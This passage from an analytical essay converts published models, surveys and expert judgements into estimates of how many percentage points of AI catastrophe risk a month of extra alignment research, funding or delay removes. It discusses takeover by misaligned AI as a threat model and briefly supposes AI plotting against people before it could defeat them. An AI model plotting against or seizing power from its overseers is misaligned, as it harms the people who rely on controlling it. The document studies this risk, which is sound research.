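Cook and Corlouer varied the funder's starting capital of $4 billion to see what extra money is worth. With 10 percent more capital, U rises by 1.5 percentage points, from 0.317 to 0.332. In the medium setting with a 2040 median, the funder spends about 12 percent of its capital a year, so an extra 10 percent equals ten months' spending. An extra month's spending therefore reduces the risk by 0.15 percentage points, and an extra million dollars reduces it by about 38 microdooms (our arithmetic, like the other conversions from this model).

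The monthly figure is proportional to the spending rate. Cook and Corlouer put actual spending in 2022 at no more than 3 percent of capital a year, which gives at most 0.04 percentage points a month. Cook later tested spending schedules with nearly all the inputs uncertain and found a best constant rate of 4 to 6 percent a year. A rate of 5 percent gives 0.06 points a month, and the 30 percent rate for a median of 2030 gives 0.38.

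That last rate may fit the starting-capital figures better than 12 percent does. With ten times the capital, U reaches 0.668. But the 2040 column uses a lognormal forecast with a median of 2040 and a 75 percent chance of AGI by 2060. Under that forecast and a 2 percent discount rate, U can be at most about 0.63, even if success is certain. The starting-capital figures therefore seem to be based on an earlier forecast of AGI or a lower discount rate. With a 2030 median, the limit is about 0.83, which is above 0.668.

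A month's money also buys much less than a month's research. The existing budget has already paid for the best opportunities, and with an exponent of 0.3, extra dollars are only 30 percent as productive as the average dollar. One more month's money thus yields about 0.3 months of research and 0.2 months of influence. On the best schedule, the last dollar is equally useful for research or influence, and Cook and Corlouer find that the funder divides spending about evenly between them. Research then accounts for about half of the 0.15 points. Dividing that half by 0.3 gives about 0.25 points for a full month's extra research output, close to the value from the log-uniform model with bounds of 1 and 1,000.

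Cook and Corlouer advise users setting the success curve to leave out cases where AGI is certain to go well or badly. These figures therefore need the same reduction as the lognormal ones to account for those cases.

### Moving along the curve

The other starting amounts show how the value of money changes with the funder's wealth. In the next table, $40 million is one month's spending for a funder with $4 billion that spends 12 percent of its capital a year. The last column gives the value of one month's spending at the same rate, or 1 percent of capital, for a funder of the size shown. Both values are averages over the range, in percentage points.

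| Starting capital (1 = $4 billion) | U | Value of $40 million | Value of 1% more capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.044 to 0.092 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.092 to 0.219 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.219 to 0.317 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 1 to 1.1 | 0.317 to 0.332 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 1.1 to 1.5 | 0.332 to 0.386 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 to 10 | 0.386 to 0.668 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

(The last two columns are our arithmetic.)

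The value of $40 million falls all the way down the column because the diminishing returns to spending outweigh the increasing returns to preparedness on the lower part of the S-shaped curve. With ten times the spending, a funder produces only twice as much new research a year and gains influence only 1.6 times as fast, so it moves up the curve slowly.

The S shape appears in the last column. A 1 percent increase is worth very little to a funder with a hundredth of the original capital, who is on the flat lower part of the curve. Between half and ten times the original capital, the same increase is worth 0.14 to 0.17 points. Each doubling in this range raises U by 10 to 12 points, so returns are nearly logarithmic, like those in the previous section. The microdoom post estimated only 1.2 points for each doubling of the workforce, mostly because it assumed that research could remove less risk.

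In practice, spending rates would vary with a funder's size rather than all being 12 percent. Cook and Corlouer find that a funder with ten times the capital should spend at a much higher rate, because it can move directly to the steep part of the curve, while a funder with a tenth of the capital should save until it can get there. A month of the smaller funder's early spending is therefore worth even less than the last column shows.

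### A warning before AGI

Most of the model's results assume that AGI arrives without notice, so any money the funder has saved is wasted. Cook and Corlouer also consider a "fire alarm", a warning after which the funder knows exactly how long remains until AGI. If the funder then spends 10 percent of its money over the final six months, U is 36 percent higher than with no alarm. If it spends 20 percent over the final year, U is 56 percent higher.

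Starting from the 0.317 above, the six-month alarm adds 11.4 percentage points, or 1.9 per month, about 13 times the value of an ordinary month's money (our arithmetic). Cook's inputs don't support saving money for the end, however, because he expected it to buy very little research after an alarm. He thought only a few people, perhaps inside the leading AI company, would have the access and skill to do the research, so he lowered the exponents to 0.05 for research and 0.1 for influence. If the funder had kept back 5 percent of its money instead of 10, it would produce only 3 percent less research in those six months and gain 7 percent less influence.

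Most of the benefit comes from the six months after the alarm. In the equations, the forecast date of AGI is used as the date of the alarm, and AGI follows six months later. Unless the user moves the forecast earlier, the alarm therefore also delays AGI by six months, during which neither research nor influence loses value. Doubling the research done before the alarm also helps, because it makes research afterwards 1.23 times as fast. Cook and Corlouer were surprised to find that the possibility of an alarm raises the best rate of spending before it.

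The size of the effect also depends on the unit of money, which should make no difference. It does so because the exponents before and after the alarm differ. By our arithmetic, counting in thousands of dollars instead of millions would shrink research after the alarm to a third of its former size relative to research before it. The 36 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to the value of the final months.

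Donors still disagree about how much money to save for the intelligence explosion. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) reports a draft in which the philosopher Will MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5 percent of its current budget before the end of 2029. She recommends 30 to 50 percent. Fire-alarm results can't settle the disagreement, because they depend heavily on what money could still buy during the intelligence explosion.

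### How the 2022 inputs have aged

The funder's wealth was the first input to prove wrong. Cook and Corlouer started from $32.3 billion held by donors in the effective altruism movement, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, and assumed that at least $4 billion of the total would go to AI risk. Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed in November 2022, a few weeks after they published. Without his fortune, the same share of the total would have been about $1.9 billion. The model gives a U of 0.219 for half the original capital, which suggests that the collapse lowered U by about 10 percentage points (our arithmetic).

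Funding has since grown well beyond the original level. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, lists how much each of the main funders of AI safety gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. We added these up and got about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. The 2026 figure is almost four times the $480 million that a $4 billion fund would have spent at 12 percent.

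Much more money may follow. The news site TNW reports that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have combined philanthropic assets estimated at roughly $370 billion. If 15 percent of that went to AI safety, the share Cook and Corlouer used for the older donors, the fund would be 14 times as large as in 2022. However, much of this wealth depends on the value of AI companies, and its owners may prefer other causes.

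With capital between 1.5 and 10 times the original, $40 million reduces the risk by about 0.03 points. But a month of spending at the 2026 rate is $154 million, which reduces it by about 0.13 points, so the monthly figure has hardly changed even though each dollar now reduces the risk much less (our arithmetic).

The timelines are more out of date. In 2022 even the earliest of the three medians was eight years away, but the AI Futures Project's November forecast for AI better than top human experts is about 14 months away. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook 2022) used the same model to estimate how much correcting a wrong forecast raises U. If a funder is certain of a 2039 median, learns that the right one is 2027, and changes its spending to match, U rises by 35 to 40 percent. Correcting the opposite mistake raises U by 20 percent. By comparison,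 50 percent more starting capital raised it by 22 percent. The forecast doesn't need to be exact, because changing the funder's confidence in either median by less than 10 percentage points made almost no difference.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, no alignment research happens unless the funder pays for it. They call this probably the model's biggest weakness. AI companies now do much alignment research themselves, and a donor's extra million adds less if those companies would solve the problem anyway. Cook and Corlouer mention an alternative in which the funder only speeds up progress that would happen without it. That version would directly estimate the value of a month of faster research, but they did not build it.

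They also assumed that AI would not speed up safety research, and expected this assumption to make little difference. If AIs end up doing most of the research, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, how much research a given budget produces would depend mostly on whether those AIs exist yet, and the output of a month's spending in 2026 would be a poor guide to the output near the deadline.

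## A survey-based race between alignment and catastrophe

People who can't say how many careers or dollars alignment requires may still have a view on when it will be solved. Apart Research collected estimates of that date from a few people at its London meeting. Bates reported a larger survey, with 42 respondents, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* and later used the answers to simulate a race between alignment and catastrophe.

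Bates is a health economist who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow. He ran the survey in 2022 among readers of that forum, the forum LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten. Fourteen respondents called themselves experts, some only marginally. They all chose to fill in a questionnaire about AI risk, so they probably worry about it more than most people who work on AI. He entered the simulation in a contest, held by the funder Open Philanthropy, on how likely a loss of control over AGI is to cause an existential catastrophe if somebody develops AGI by 2070.

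### From a chain of probabilities to a race

The simulation starts from a 2021 report in which Joe Carlsmith divided an AI catastrophe into six steps that must all happen. He multiplied their probabilities to estimate a risk of about 5 percent by 2070, and later raised the estimate to about 10 percent. Bates kept this structure but assumed that AGI would be invented, and added a step to exclude catastrophes that somebody causes on purpose. The table shows the survey's average probability for each step, assuming the steps above it have happened.

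| Step | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI receives inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
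| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| All six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |

This chain contains no dates, so it can't be used to estimate the value of a month of faster research. The simulation adds dates by treating the chain as one of three competitors in a race, and whichever comes first decides the outcome. The second is a solution to alignment so complete that the risk of losing control drops to zero. The third is any other catastrophe, such as a permanent totalitarian regime, a deadly pandemic or the deliberate use of AI to kill or subjugate people. The chain's second step already includes the chance that alignment needs no special effort, so the race counts only alignment solutions that take work.

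The computer runs this race thousands of times, each time picking dates at random from those the respondents gave. The probabilities of the steps stay fixed at their simple averages, so any change in the result must come from the dates. With these averages, the chain gives a risk of about 9.8 percent. The table's 18.7 percent is higher because it uses the geometric mean of odds instead.

### Why uncertain dates lower the risk

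The median respondent expected a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was asked, and a solution to alignment in 2060. If every respondent had given exactly these dates, alignment would always come three to six years too late, and the risk would be the full 9.8 percent. Speeding up research by one month would then not reduce the risk, but speeding it up by six years would eliminate it.

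When the dates vary, the risk of an out-of-control catastrophe falls to 6.7 percent. In some runs, alignment comes early and catastrophe late, so alignment comes first. In others, alignment comes late and catastrophe early, but these runs don't offset the reduction in risk, because alignment that comes 40 years too late does no more harm than alignment that comes four years too late. If the median dates had put alignment first, the same spread would have raised the risk, because catastrophe would have come first in some runs.

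By our arithmetic, this change reduces the risk by about 32 percent, though the contest entry mistakenly calls it a 30 percent increase in one place.

Humanity doesn't benefit from all of the fall, because in some runs another catastrophe comes first. According to the entry, quite a lot of the probability moved to outcomes such as nuclear war and totalitarian rule. The part of the fall due to alignment research is therefore smaller than 3.1 percentage points.

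The fall in risk also depends on how late a solution can come and still help. About 20 percent of the respondents expected alignment before catastrophe, but only one expected it before the invention of AGI. In the simulation, a solution can arrive years after AGI and still prevent disaster. If the point of no return comes well before the visible catastrophe, as Kokotajlo argues, many of those solutions would come too late.

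### A tenth of a point per year

He ran the model with AGI invented in 2024 and again with AGI invented in 2070. The later date roughly halved the risk of an out-of-control catastrophe. From this he estimated that each year of delay raises the chance of a good future with AI by about 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.008 points a month (our arithmetic). He added that he wasn't really confident the model was sophisticated enough for such a judgement.

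This is the value of delaying AGI by a month. It differs slightly from the value of finishing alignment research a month earlier, because in this model a later AGI leaves more time for a totalitarian regime to arise first.

The figure is low because it is an average over 46 years, or 552 months. Delay can remove at most the 9.8 points of risk in the chain, so the average month can remove at most 0.018 points. A month can remove more in a close race. If the two dates had the same median and the gap between them had a spread of ten years, a month would remove 0.033 points at the same q (our arithmetic, like the other calculations below).

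We can check the average against the bell-curve formula for two uncertain dates. The middle of the range for catastrophe is 4.5 years before the median date for alignment, which we use as the mean gap. With a standard deviation of 30 years and a risk if late (q) of 10 percent, a month of faster research reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.011 points. With a q of 100 percent, the same dates would give 0.11 points. The estimate is low because q is low and the dates are very widely spread, and the gap between the dates has little effect.

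We assumed the standard deviation of 30 years. Ten of the 42 respondents expected AGI in 2070 or later, which suggests a spread of decades, although the simulation moved those dates forward to meet the contest's terms. If alignment caused all of the fall in risk, alignment work is late in 68 percent of runs. A bell curve with a gap of 4.5 years and a standard deviation of about nine years gives that result, and a month of faster research then lowers the risk by 0.031 points. A standard deviation of 30 years also gives 68 percent if alignment is impossible in 28 percent of runs. A month then lowers the risk by 0.008 points, the same as the average from the simulation.

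The second explanation fits the survey better. Some respondents gave no date for alignment, and the simulation treats them as believing it will never happen. Among those who expected alignment within a century, 65 percent put it before catastrophe. The respondents who put alignment first were only about 20 percent of the whole sample, or slightly more with near ties, so fewer than half of all respondents could have expected alignment within a century. The median of 2060 must leave out many of those who did not. If alignment never comes in 60 percent of runs, a month of faster research lowers the risk by only 0.004 points, and other catastrophes account for nearly half of that reduction.

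### One survey, several values of q

The value of a month is proportional to q, and the same 42 people's answers support very different values of q. The next table uses a 4.5-year gap throughout and leaves out the chance that alignment is impossible. Its last two columns are in percentage points per month.

| How the answers become a risk if late | q | 30-year spread | 10-year spread |
|---|---|---|---|
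| Mix different people's answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Average each step, then multiply (the race model) | 9.8% | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| Multiply each person's steps, then average | 17.3% | 0.019 | 0.052 |
| Ask for the total risk directly, all respondents | 23.2% | 0.025 | 0.070 |
| Ask for the total risk directly, experts | 39.1% | 0.043 | 0.12 |

(The monthly values are our arithmetic.)

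The 1.6 percent was the earlier essay's headline estimate. Bates built 5,000 artificial forecasts, taking the answer for each step from a randomly chosen respondent. The answers in each forecast are multiplied together, so a single low answer makes the result low however high the others are. As a result, the risk was below 3 percent in most forecasts, though it was at least 50 percent in about one in 20. Bates summarised the forecasts with the geometric mean of their odds, which gives the many low forecasts great weight.

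In comments on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, readers objected that the geometric mean of odds is the wrong average for making decisions. One of them described a bet that wins $80 or loses $20, where the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1 percent or 49 percent. Using the simple average, 25 percent, the bet gains $5 on average. Using the geometric mean of odds, about 9 percent, it looks like a bad bet (our arithmetic for both results). The post's author replied that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean and cared more about the whole distribution. The simple average is correct for the value of a month, because that value is proportional to q.

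Even with a simple average, one must choose whether to average people's answers for each step or their total risks. Another reader imagined one person who gives each of six steps a 10 percent probability and a second who gives each step 99 percent. Their total risks are one in a million and 94 percent, which average 47 percent. Averaging their answers for each step before multiplying gives only 2.6 percent (our arithmetic), because it treats a person's answer for one step as unrelated to their answers for the others.

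In the survey, averaging people gives 17.3 percent and averaging steps gives a little under 10 percent. Missing answers may explain some of the difference, but the author estimated that mixing people's answers might be cutting his results by about half. He had already called the method "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated. Mixing would be reasonable if people's consistent optimism or pessimism were only an error of judgement. If it reflects different views of how AI works, each person's answers should be kept together, and the race model's q is too low by nearly half.

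Some readers objected that any chain of this kind makes the risk look too low. People who feel unsure tend to answer close to 50 percent, and few remember to assume that all the earlier steps have already happened. Six such answers multiply to a small number even if nobody believes the result. The respondents' answers give this objection modest support, since their direct estimates averaged 23.2 percent, while the estimates calculated from their steps averaged 18.7 percent by the same method. One commenter expected the opposite bias from a survey that lists things that must all go right for humanity to survive, as the AI researcher Nate Soares has proposed.

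### What the race leaves out

The simulation picks dates for alignment and catastrophe from different respondents, so it also loses any correlation between the two dates. If people who give an early date for one tend to give an early date for the other, the simulated gap between the dates varies too much and the estimated value of a month is too low.

The author also concedes that his model treats alignment as a single event that removes all risk, though he thinks people might accept a solution that reduced it to a tolerable level. In an experimental version, he also counted a reliable test of whether an AI is aligned as a solution, if it came before anyone exposed an AI to high-risk inputs. This shifted a substantial part of the probability of AI catastrophe to alignment. He guesses that a plausible model with several stages of alignment could halve the risk again, but says he doesn't understand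 the technical side well enough to build one.

In his model, only time limits progress. If money or skilled researchers are the real constraint, a year of delay could bring much less than a year's progress, and governments might change their funding as the danger grew. Carlsmith's chain avoids these errors because it doesn't include the speed of research. Bates also found that survey respondents had different ideas of what "alignment" meant, so their dates may refer to different achievements. He gave them no way to describe a distribution, and some said that a single number couldn't express a view with two peaks.

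The survey's dates are old. In their November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts would arrive before 2028, decades before the survey's median date for catastrophe. Moving the deadline to the end of 2027, while keeping the date for solving alignment at 2060 and the spread at 30 years, lowers the value of a month from 0.011 to about 0.006 points (our arithmetic). But few people who accept the new deadline would keep the other two numbers, because they also expect AI to speed up alignment research.

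His main defence is that he set out to show that a model's structure matters. He thinks people who study AI risk have spent far more effort refining probabilities than questioning how to combine them, so work on structure will now improve their estimates more than further refinement would. He doubts that his own change is the most important one, and would be surprised if an expert couldn't easily find another with twice the effect.

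His own survey gives little support to his argument about the total risk. Letting the dates vary lowered that risk by about a third, whereas averaging the same answers in different ways changes it by more than a factor of ten. His argument is stronger for the value of a month, which nobody could calculate from the original chain.

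## Judgement-based estimates of what extra lead time is worth

Some researchers estimate directly how much extra time would reduce the risk, without estimating the two dates. They usually express this as lead time, which is the time a leading AI developer or government can spend on safety before it must move on to more capable systems. An extra month of lead time is the same as a month's delay in the terms used earlier. Most of the numerical estimates imply an average reduction in risk of between 0.25 and 0.65 percentage points per extra month. However, they usually assume that people would also put much more effort into safety, so the extra time accounts for only part of the reduction. We calculated all the monthly figures in this section from the estimators' own numbers.

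### A two-year pause

In a 2025 online discussion, a supporter of slowing AI down estimated that a well-timed two-year pause would reduce the risk of takeover by about half, or maybe a third. Takeover here means that a misaligned AI seizes a large share of power against its developers' intentions. The supporter put that risk at 30 percent, so the pause would remove 10 to 15 percentage points, or an average of 0.42 to 0.63 points a month.

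The 30 percent applies only if somebody builds transformative AI, which the supporter thought 85 percent likely. Allowing for the other 15 percent lowers the range to between 0.35 and 0.53 points per month. However, the pause would happen only under certain conditions. If those arose in 70 percent of cases, the 10 to 15 points would come from fewer months of actual pause, and each month would be worth 0.6 to 0.9 points.

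The pause would begin when AI could do all the work relevant to safety, and would stop only the growth of general capability. Companies could keep selling their existing systems and perhaps make them cheaper. The supporter wanted at least two and a half years between AI that matches expert human researchers and AI far beyond any human. Without a pause, that interval might be less than a year, possibly less than four months.

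In that case, people would have only a few months to work on alignment with highly capable AI before they had to hand the work over to it, and companies would be spending perhaps 7 percent of their effort on safety. A pause could turn this into two years at 70 percent. That is ten times as long at ten times the intensity, or a hundred times as much work. The supporter argued that an increase this large would reduce the risk by a decent amount on most guesses about the returns to research, but did not derive the half or the third from a formula.

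If returns are logarithmic, as in the log-uniform model, a hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, and each removes 5 to 7.5 points. The next table divides the pause on that assumption, with "a few months" set at 2.4 months so that two years is ten times as long.

| Part of the pause | Total reduction in risk | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 3.6 to 5.3 points | 3.6 to 5.3 points |
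| Months 2 to 6 | 3.5 to 5.3 points | 0.70 to 1.05 points |
| Months 7 to 12 | 1.5 to 2.2 points | 0.24 to 0.36 points |
| Months 13 to 24 | 1.5 to 2.2 points | 0.12 to 0.19 points |

(Our arithmetic.)

The first month is worth so much because, at 70 percent effort, it alone adds four times as much work as people would otherwise have done in the whole interval. The last month is worth only 0.09 to 0.14 points. The supporter's estimate therefore doesn't imply that any particular month is worth about half a point.

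It also combines the effect of more time with the effect of more effort. On the same assumption, raising effort from 7 to 70 percent without any delay would reduce the risk by 5 to 7.5 points. Extending the 2.4 months to 24 while keeping effort at 7 percent would remove the other 5 to 7.5 points, or 0.23 to 0.35 points for each month added. This lower range applies if companies would carry on as before during a pause.

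These figures also leave out the research done before the interval. The supporter expected a lot of that research but doubted that enough of it would carry over to much more capable systems. If the part that carries over equals six times what people would do in the interval without a pause, the pause multiplies the total usable research by 15 instead of 100. If the pause still removes 10 to 15 points, the first month is worth 1.7 to 2.6 points, about half as much as in the table.

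The supporter also calculated the smallest benefit that would justify a delay, counting only people alive today. If a year's delay is as bad as 0.5 percent of them dying, and a takeover is as bad as 60 percent of them dying, then a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes at least about a fortieth of the takeover risk, which is 0.75 percentage points a year, or 0.06 a month. The two-year pause removes seven to ten times as much on average, and with logarithmic returns even its last month removes more than the minimum. A longer pause would remain worthwhile up to a total of roughly three to four years.

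### Whether research would continue during a pause

Another participant in the discussion put the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4 percent, and doubted that a one-year pause would meaningfully reduce it. A one-year pause that removed a tenth of that risk would lower it by 0.03 percentage points for each month of the pause, and one that removed all of it would lower it by 0.33 points a month.

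The two agree fairly closely about extinction. The supporter guessed that a takeover has a one in four chance of killing everyone, which makes the chance of extinction about 6 percent. A pause that cut this by a third or a half would be worth 0.09 to 0.13 percentage points a month. They disagree mainly about what a pause would accomplish. *AI pause can be the best course of action* argues that people debate the initial risk too much and whether pausing would reduce it too little. It puts the initial risk at 70 percent but says a pause could make sense even at 5 percent.

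The sceptic argued that safety research depends on feedback from building AI and using it in the real world, and that a pause would interrupt this feedback. Past experience partly supports this argument. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, and much of their theory has turned out to have little bearing on modern systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that when many people demanded a pause in 2023, models could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now favours slowing down because researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how alignment succeeds and fails.

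The supporter replied that a fast takeoff would itself eliminate the feedback. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it in a few months, people have hardly any time to learn from the systems they are about to rely on, and lessons from earlier systems may not apply. A pause at that point would give them that time. If early research is as useless as the sceptic thinks, more of the work has to wait until the relevant systems exist, so time at that stage is more valuable. The supporter saw no need for a pause if progress would be slow anyway.

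The sceptic also feared that enforcing a pause would concentrate power and delay great benefits. The supporter expected a fast takeoff to concentrate power more, because most people would have no time to notice and respond. Both arguments are relevant to whether a month's delay is worth having, but not to how much a month's research reduces the risk of takeover.

In a related discussion, a researcher who put the risk of AI takeover at about 35 percent thought takeover would be about a third as likely if near-human AI existed for three years before superintelligence. The 35 percent presumably includes some scenarios with those three years, so the risk without them must be at least that high. Three years would then remove at least 23 percentage points, or 0.65 a month. The researcher was imagining naturally gradual progress, and three years gained by government order might be worth less if,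 for instance, companies prepared to race as soon as the order ended.

Critics responded that even if progress is gradual, people must at some point trust AI that is strong enough to take over, using methods they could test only on weaker AI. The researcher answered that the two kinds of system might be similar in the ways that matter. AI might also start plotting against people long before it could defeat them, which would leave time to test remedies. Or it might become better than people at alignment research long before it wanted to harm them, and extra time would help in either case.

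Somebody who thinks alignment is impossible can still want a delay. One person in the discussion of the two-year pause called alignment a fairy tale and estimated a 40.5 percent chance that people lose control within 20 years, but supported delay to get more good years before the catastrophe. On that view, a month of delay is worth nothing by the measure we are using, because the catastrophe is just as likely and only comes later.

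### Ten years of lead time or none

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates takeover risk under different amounts of political will. In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides ten years for safety work, and he puts the risk at 7 percent. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company has two to nine months and spends them on alignment. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. In Plan E, there is hardly any effort, and he puts the risk at 75 percent.

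If Plan E provides no lead time, Plan A has 120 more months of it and a risk 68 points lower, a difference of 0.57 points a month. Lead time accounts for only part of this difference, because the plans also differ in other ways. Under Plan A, governments cooperate, companies invest heavily in safety, and AI progresses slowly and under control. Under Plan E, almost nobody is trying to reduce the risk. If the companies in Plan E had ten more years and used them as they had used the years before, the risk would presumably fall by much less than 68 points.

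A separate estimate from early 2026 puts the overall risk of takeover at about 40 percent, but at perhaps 20 percent if Anthropic had a three-month lead. If we place that 20 percent between Greenblatt's two figures, the first three months of lead remove 55 percentage points of risk, or 18 a month, and the next 117 months remove only 13, or 0.11 a month. Three months can't plausibly reduce the risk that much by themselves, so most of the fall must come from replacing companies that barely try to prevent takeover with one that does try.

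*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* does more to separate the effect of extra time from the effect of how people use it. It is by a co-author of AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international slowdown. AI 2040 also labels its plans with letters, where Plan A is a deal between the United States and China and Plan D is a race to superintelligence. The post gives the chance of a "great future" in three cases.

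| Case | Chance of a great future | Gain over no slowdown, per month |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 20% | – |
| Ten years of uniform limits on computing power | 50% | 0.25 points |
| Ten years of a well-run Plan A | 95% | 0.63 points |

(The monthly gains are our arithmetic.)

Both slowdowns last ten years, so the 45-point difference comes entirely from how people run them. Under the uniform limits, regulators can't tell safety research from other AI research, so they hold back both. Under Plan A, researchers build more capable AI early and use it to speed up alignment work, which the author thinks might take hundreds or thousands of years at human speed. They also study the kinds of AI that will matter later, and companies accept less efficient designs that are easier to oversee. The author would give up several years of slowdown for much better regulatory decisions, and thinks five well-used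 years could reduce the risk far more than ten badly used ones.

These figures cover more than takeover risk, because AI could stay under control and the future still turn out badly, for example under a dictatorship. The 95 percent applies only if the plan goes well. One of the author's colleagues estimates a chance of about 50 percent that such a deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. If either returned the chance of a great future to 20 percent, the overall chance would be 57.5 percent, and the gain over no slowdown would be 0.31 percentage points a month. A breakdown could also leave the world worse off than if it had never slowed down, because the computing power accumulated during the deal would speed up the race afterwards.

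In comments collected in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Greenblatt says that the plan is unlikely to happen but that lower-quality versions of it would still be good. Nate Soares doubts that the extra years would produce a solution, because he expects people working on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers. His main hope is that the plan might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop development altogether. On that view, more research reduces the risk mostly by showing how hard the problem is.

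### What "an extra year or two" could mean

Amodei made the best-known recent claim about the value of extra time in his September 2026 essay. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong if companies used it to advance alignment, but he gave no number. Altman, Musk and Hassabis soon endorsed the essay, and their statements in The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* contain no numbers either.

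To turn the claim into a monthly figure, we need a starting risk and a number for "greatly". The next table assumes the extra time halves the risk.

| Starting risk | Halved in one year | Halved in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 8% (David Dalrymple) | 0.21 to 0.33 | 0.10 to 0.17 |
| 30% (supporter of the two-year pause) | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 50% (Paul Christiano) | 2.08 | 1.04 |
| 70% (*AI pause can be the best course of action*) | 2.92 | 1.46 |

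(Our arithmetic, in percentage points per month.)

Dalrymple is a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In January 2026, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment makes no further progress. By his new estimate, all future alignment research can remove at most 5 to 8 points of extinction risk, compared with up to 50 before. Spread over two years, that is no more than 0.33 points a month.

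Christiano's 50 percent estimate is for a world that builds AI as fast and as easily as it can. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He gives no figure for that case, so his views don't imply a value for a month of lead time. In Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano warns that if a company held back a very powerful system for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen. A company with weak security may therefore have less lead time than it appears. Partly for that reason, he wants to slow down now and improve security and governance, so that slowing down later is possible.

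Members of the AI Futures Project think one or two years is far too little. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on people's choices. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international deal, because the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. He does not expect anyone to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help.

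This is compatible with Amodei's claim in September that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If two years halved a 50 percent risk, each month would reduce it by an average of just over one percentage point, but the remaining 25 percent would be far from very small. If the risk kept halving every two years, it would reach 1 percent after about eleven years, having fallen by an average of 0.36 points a month.

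### From policies to months

Governments and companies can gain lead time by adopting rules that slow AI development, and Lifland reports his group's estimates of how much delay several such rules would bring. One is a waiting period, during which companies may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei suggests an initial period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimates that, if the waiting period began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, it would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both estimates are medians of very wide distributions.

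The waiting period would therefore lengthen the interval between these two milestones by roughly one and a half to three months. That interval is close to the one the two-year pause is meant to extend. If it would otherwise last 2.4 months, and companies spent 7 percent of their effort on safety, the extra time would remove about 1.1 to 2.6 points of risk under the logarithmic assumption. The rule lets companies use the new model for safety research while they wait. If they raised their safety effort to 70 percent during the extra months, the delay would remove 4.3 to 8.5 points.

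Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day waiting period. Lifland's group expects that keeping this up throughout the takeoff would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The interval between them would then be about two weeks longer, which is worth 0.4 to 0.6 points if effort on safety is at 7 percent.

Delaying the initial training of a new model for six weeks, while other research continues, achieves much less. In the group's model, this puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. If each month of delay reduces the risk by 0.42 to 0.63 points, the average for the two-year pause, those days reduce it by 0.03 to 0.06 points.

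## Models that assume how fast risk falls

Several models of when to build superintelligence assume that safety research removes a certain percentage of the remaining risk each year, then calculate how long people should wait. Because the modeller chooses that percentage, the results aren't evidence of how much a month of research reduces the risk. They do show what the chosen percentage implies, including how quickly the value of a month shrinks as the risk falls and when waiting another month stops being worthwhile.

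### The rate as a monthly figure

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses the simplest version. Let p₀ be the probability of catastrophe if people launched AGI today, and g the fraction of the risk that a year of safety work removes. Then

r = −ln(1 − g)

P(t) = p₀ × exp(−rt)

where P(t) is the probability of catastrophe if they launch after t years. Waiting one more month at that point lowers it by

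P(t) × (1 − exp(−r/12))

If g is 10 percent, a month removes 0.87 percent of the remaining risk, which is 0.44 percentage points when the risk is 50 percent and 0.09 points when the risk is 10 percent. We calculated these figures and the other conversions of his rates ourselves.

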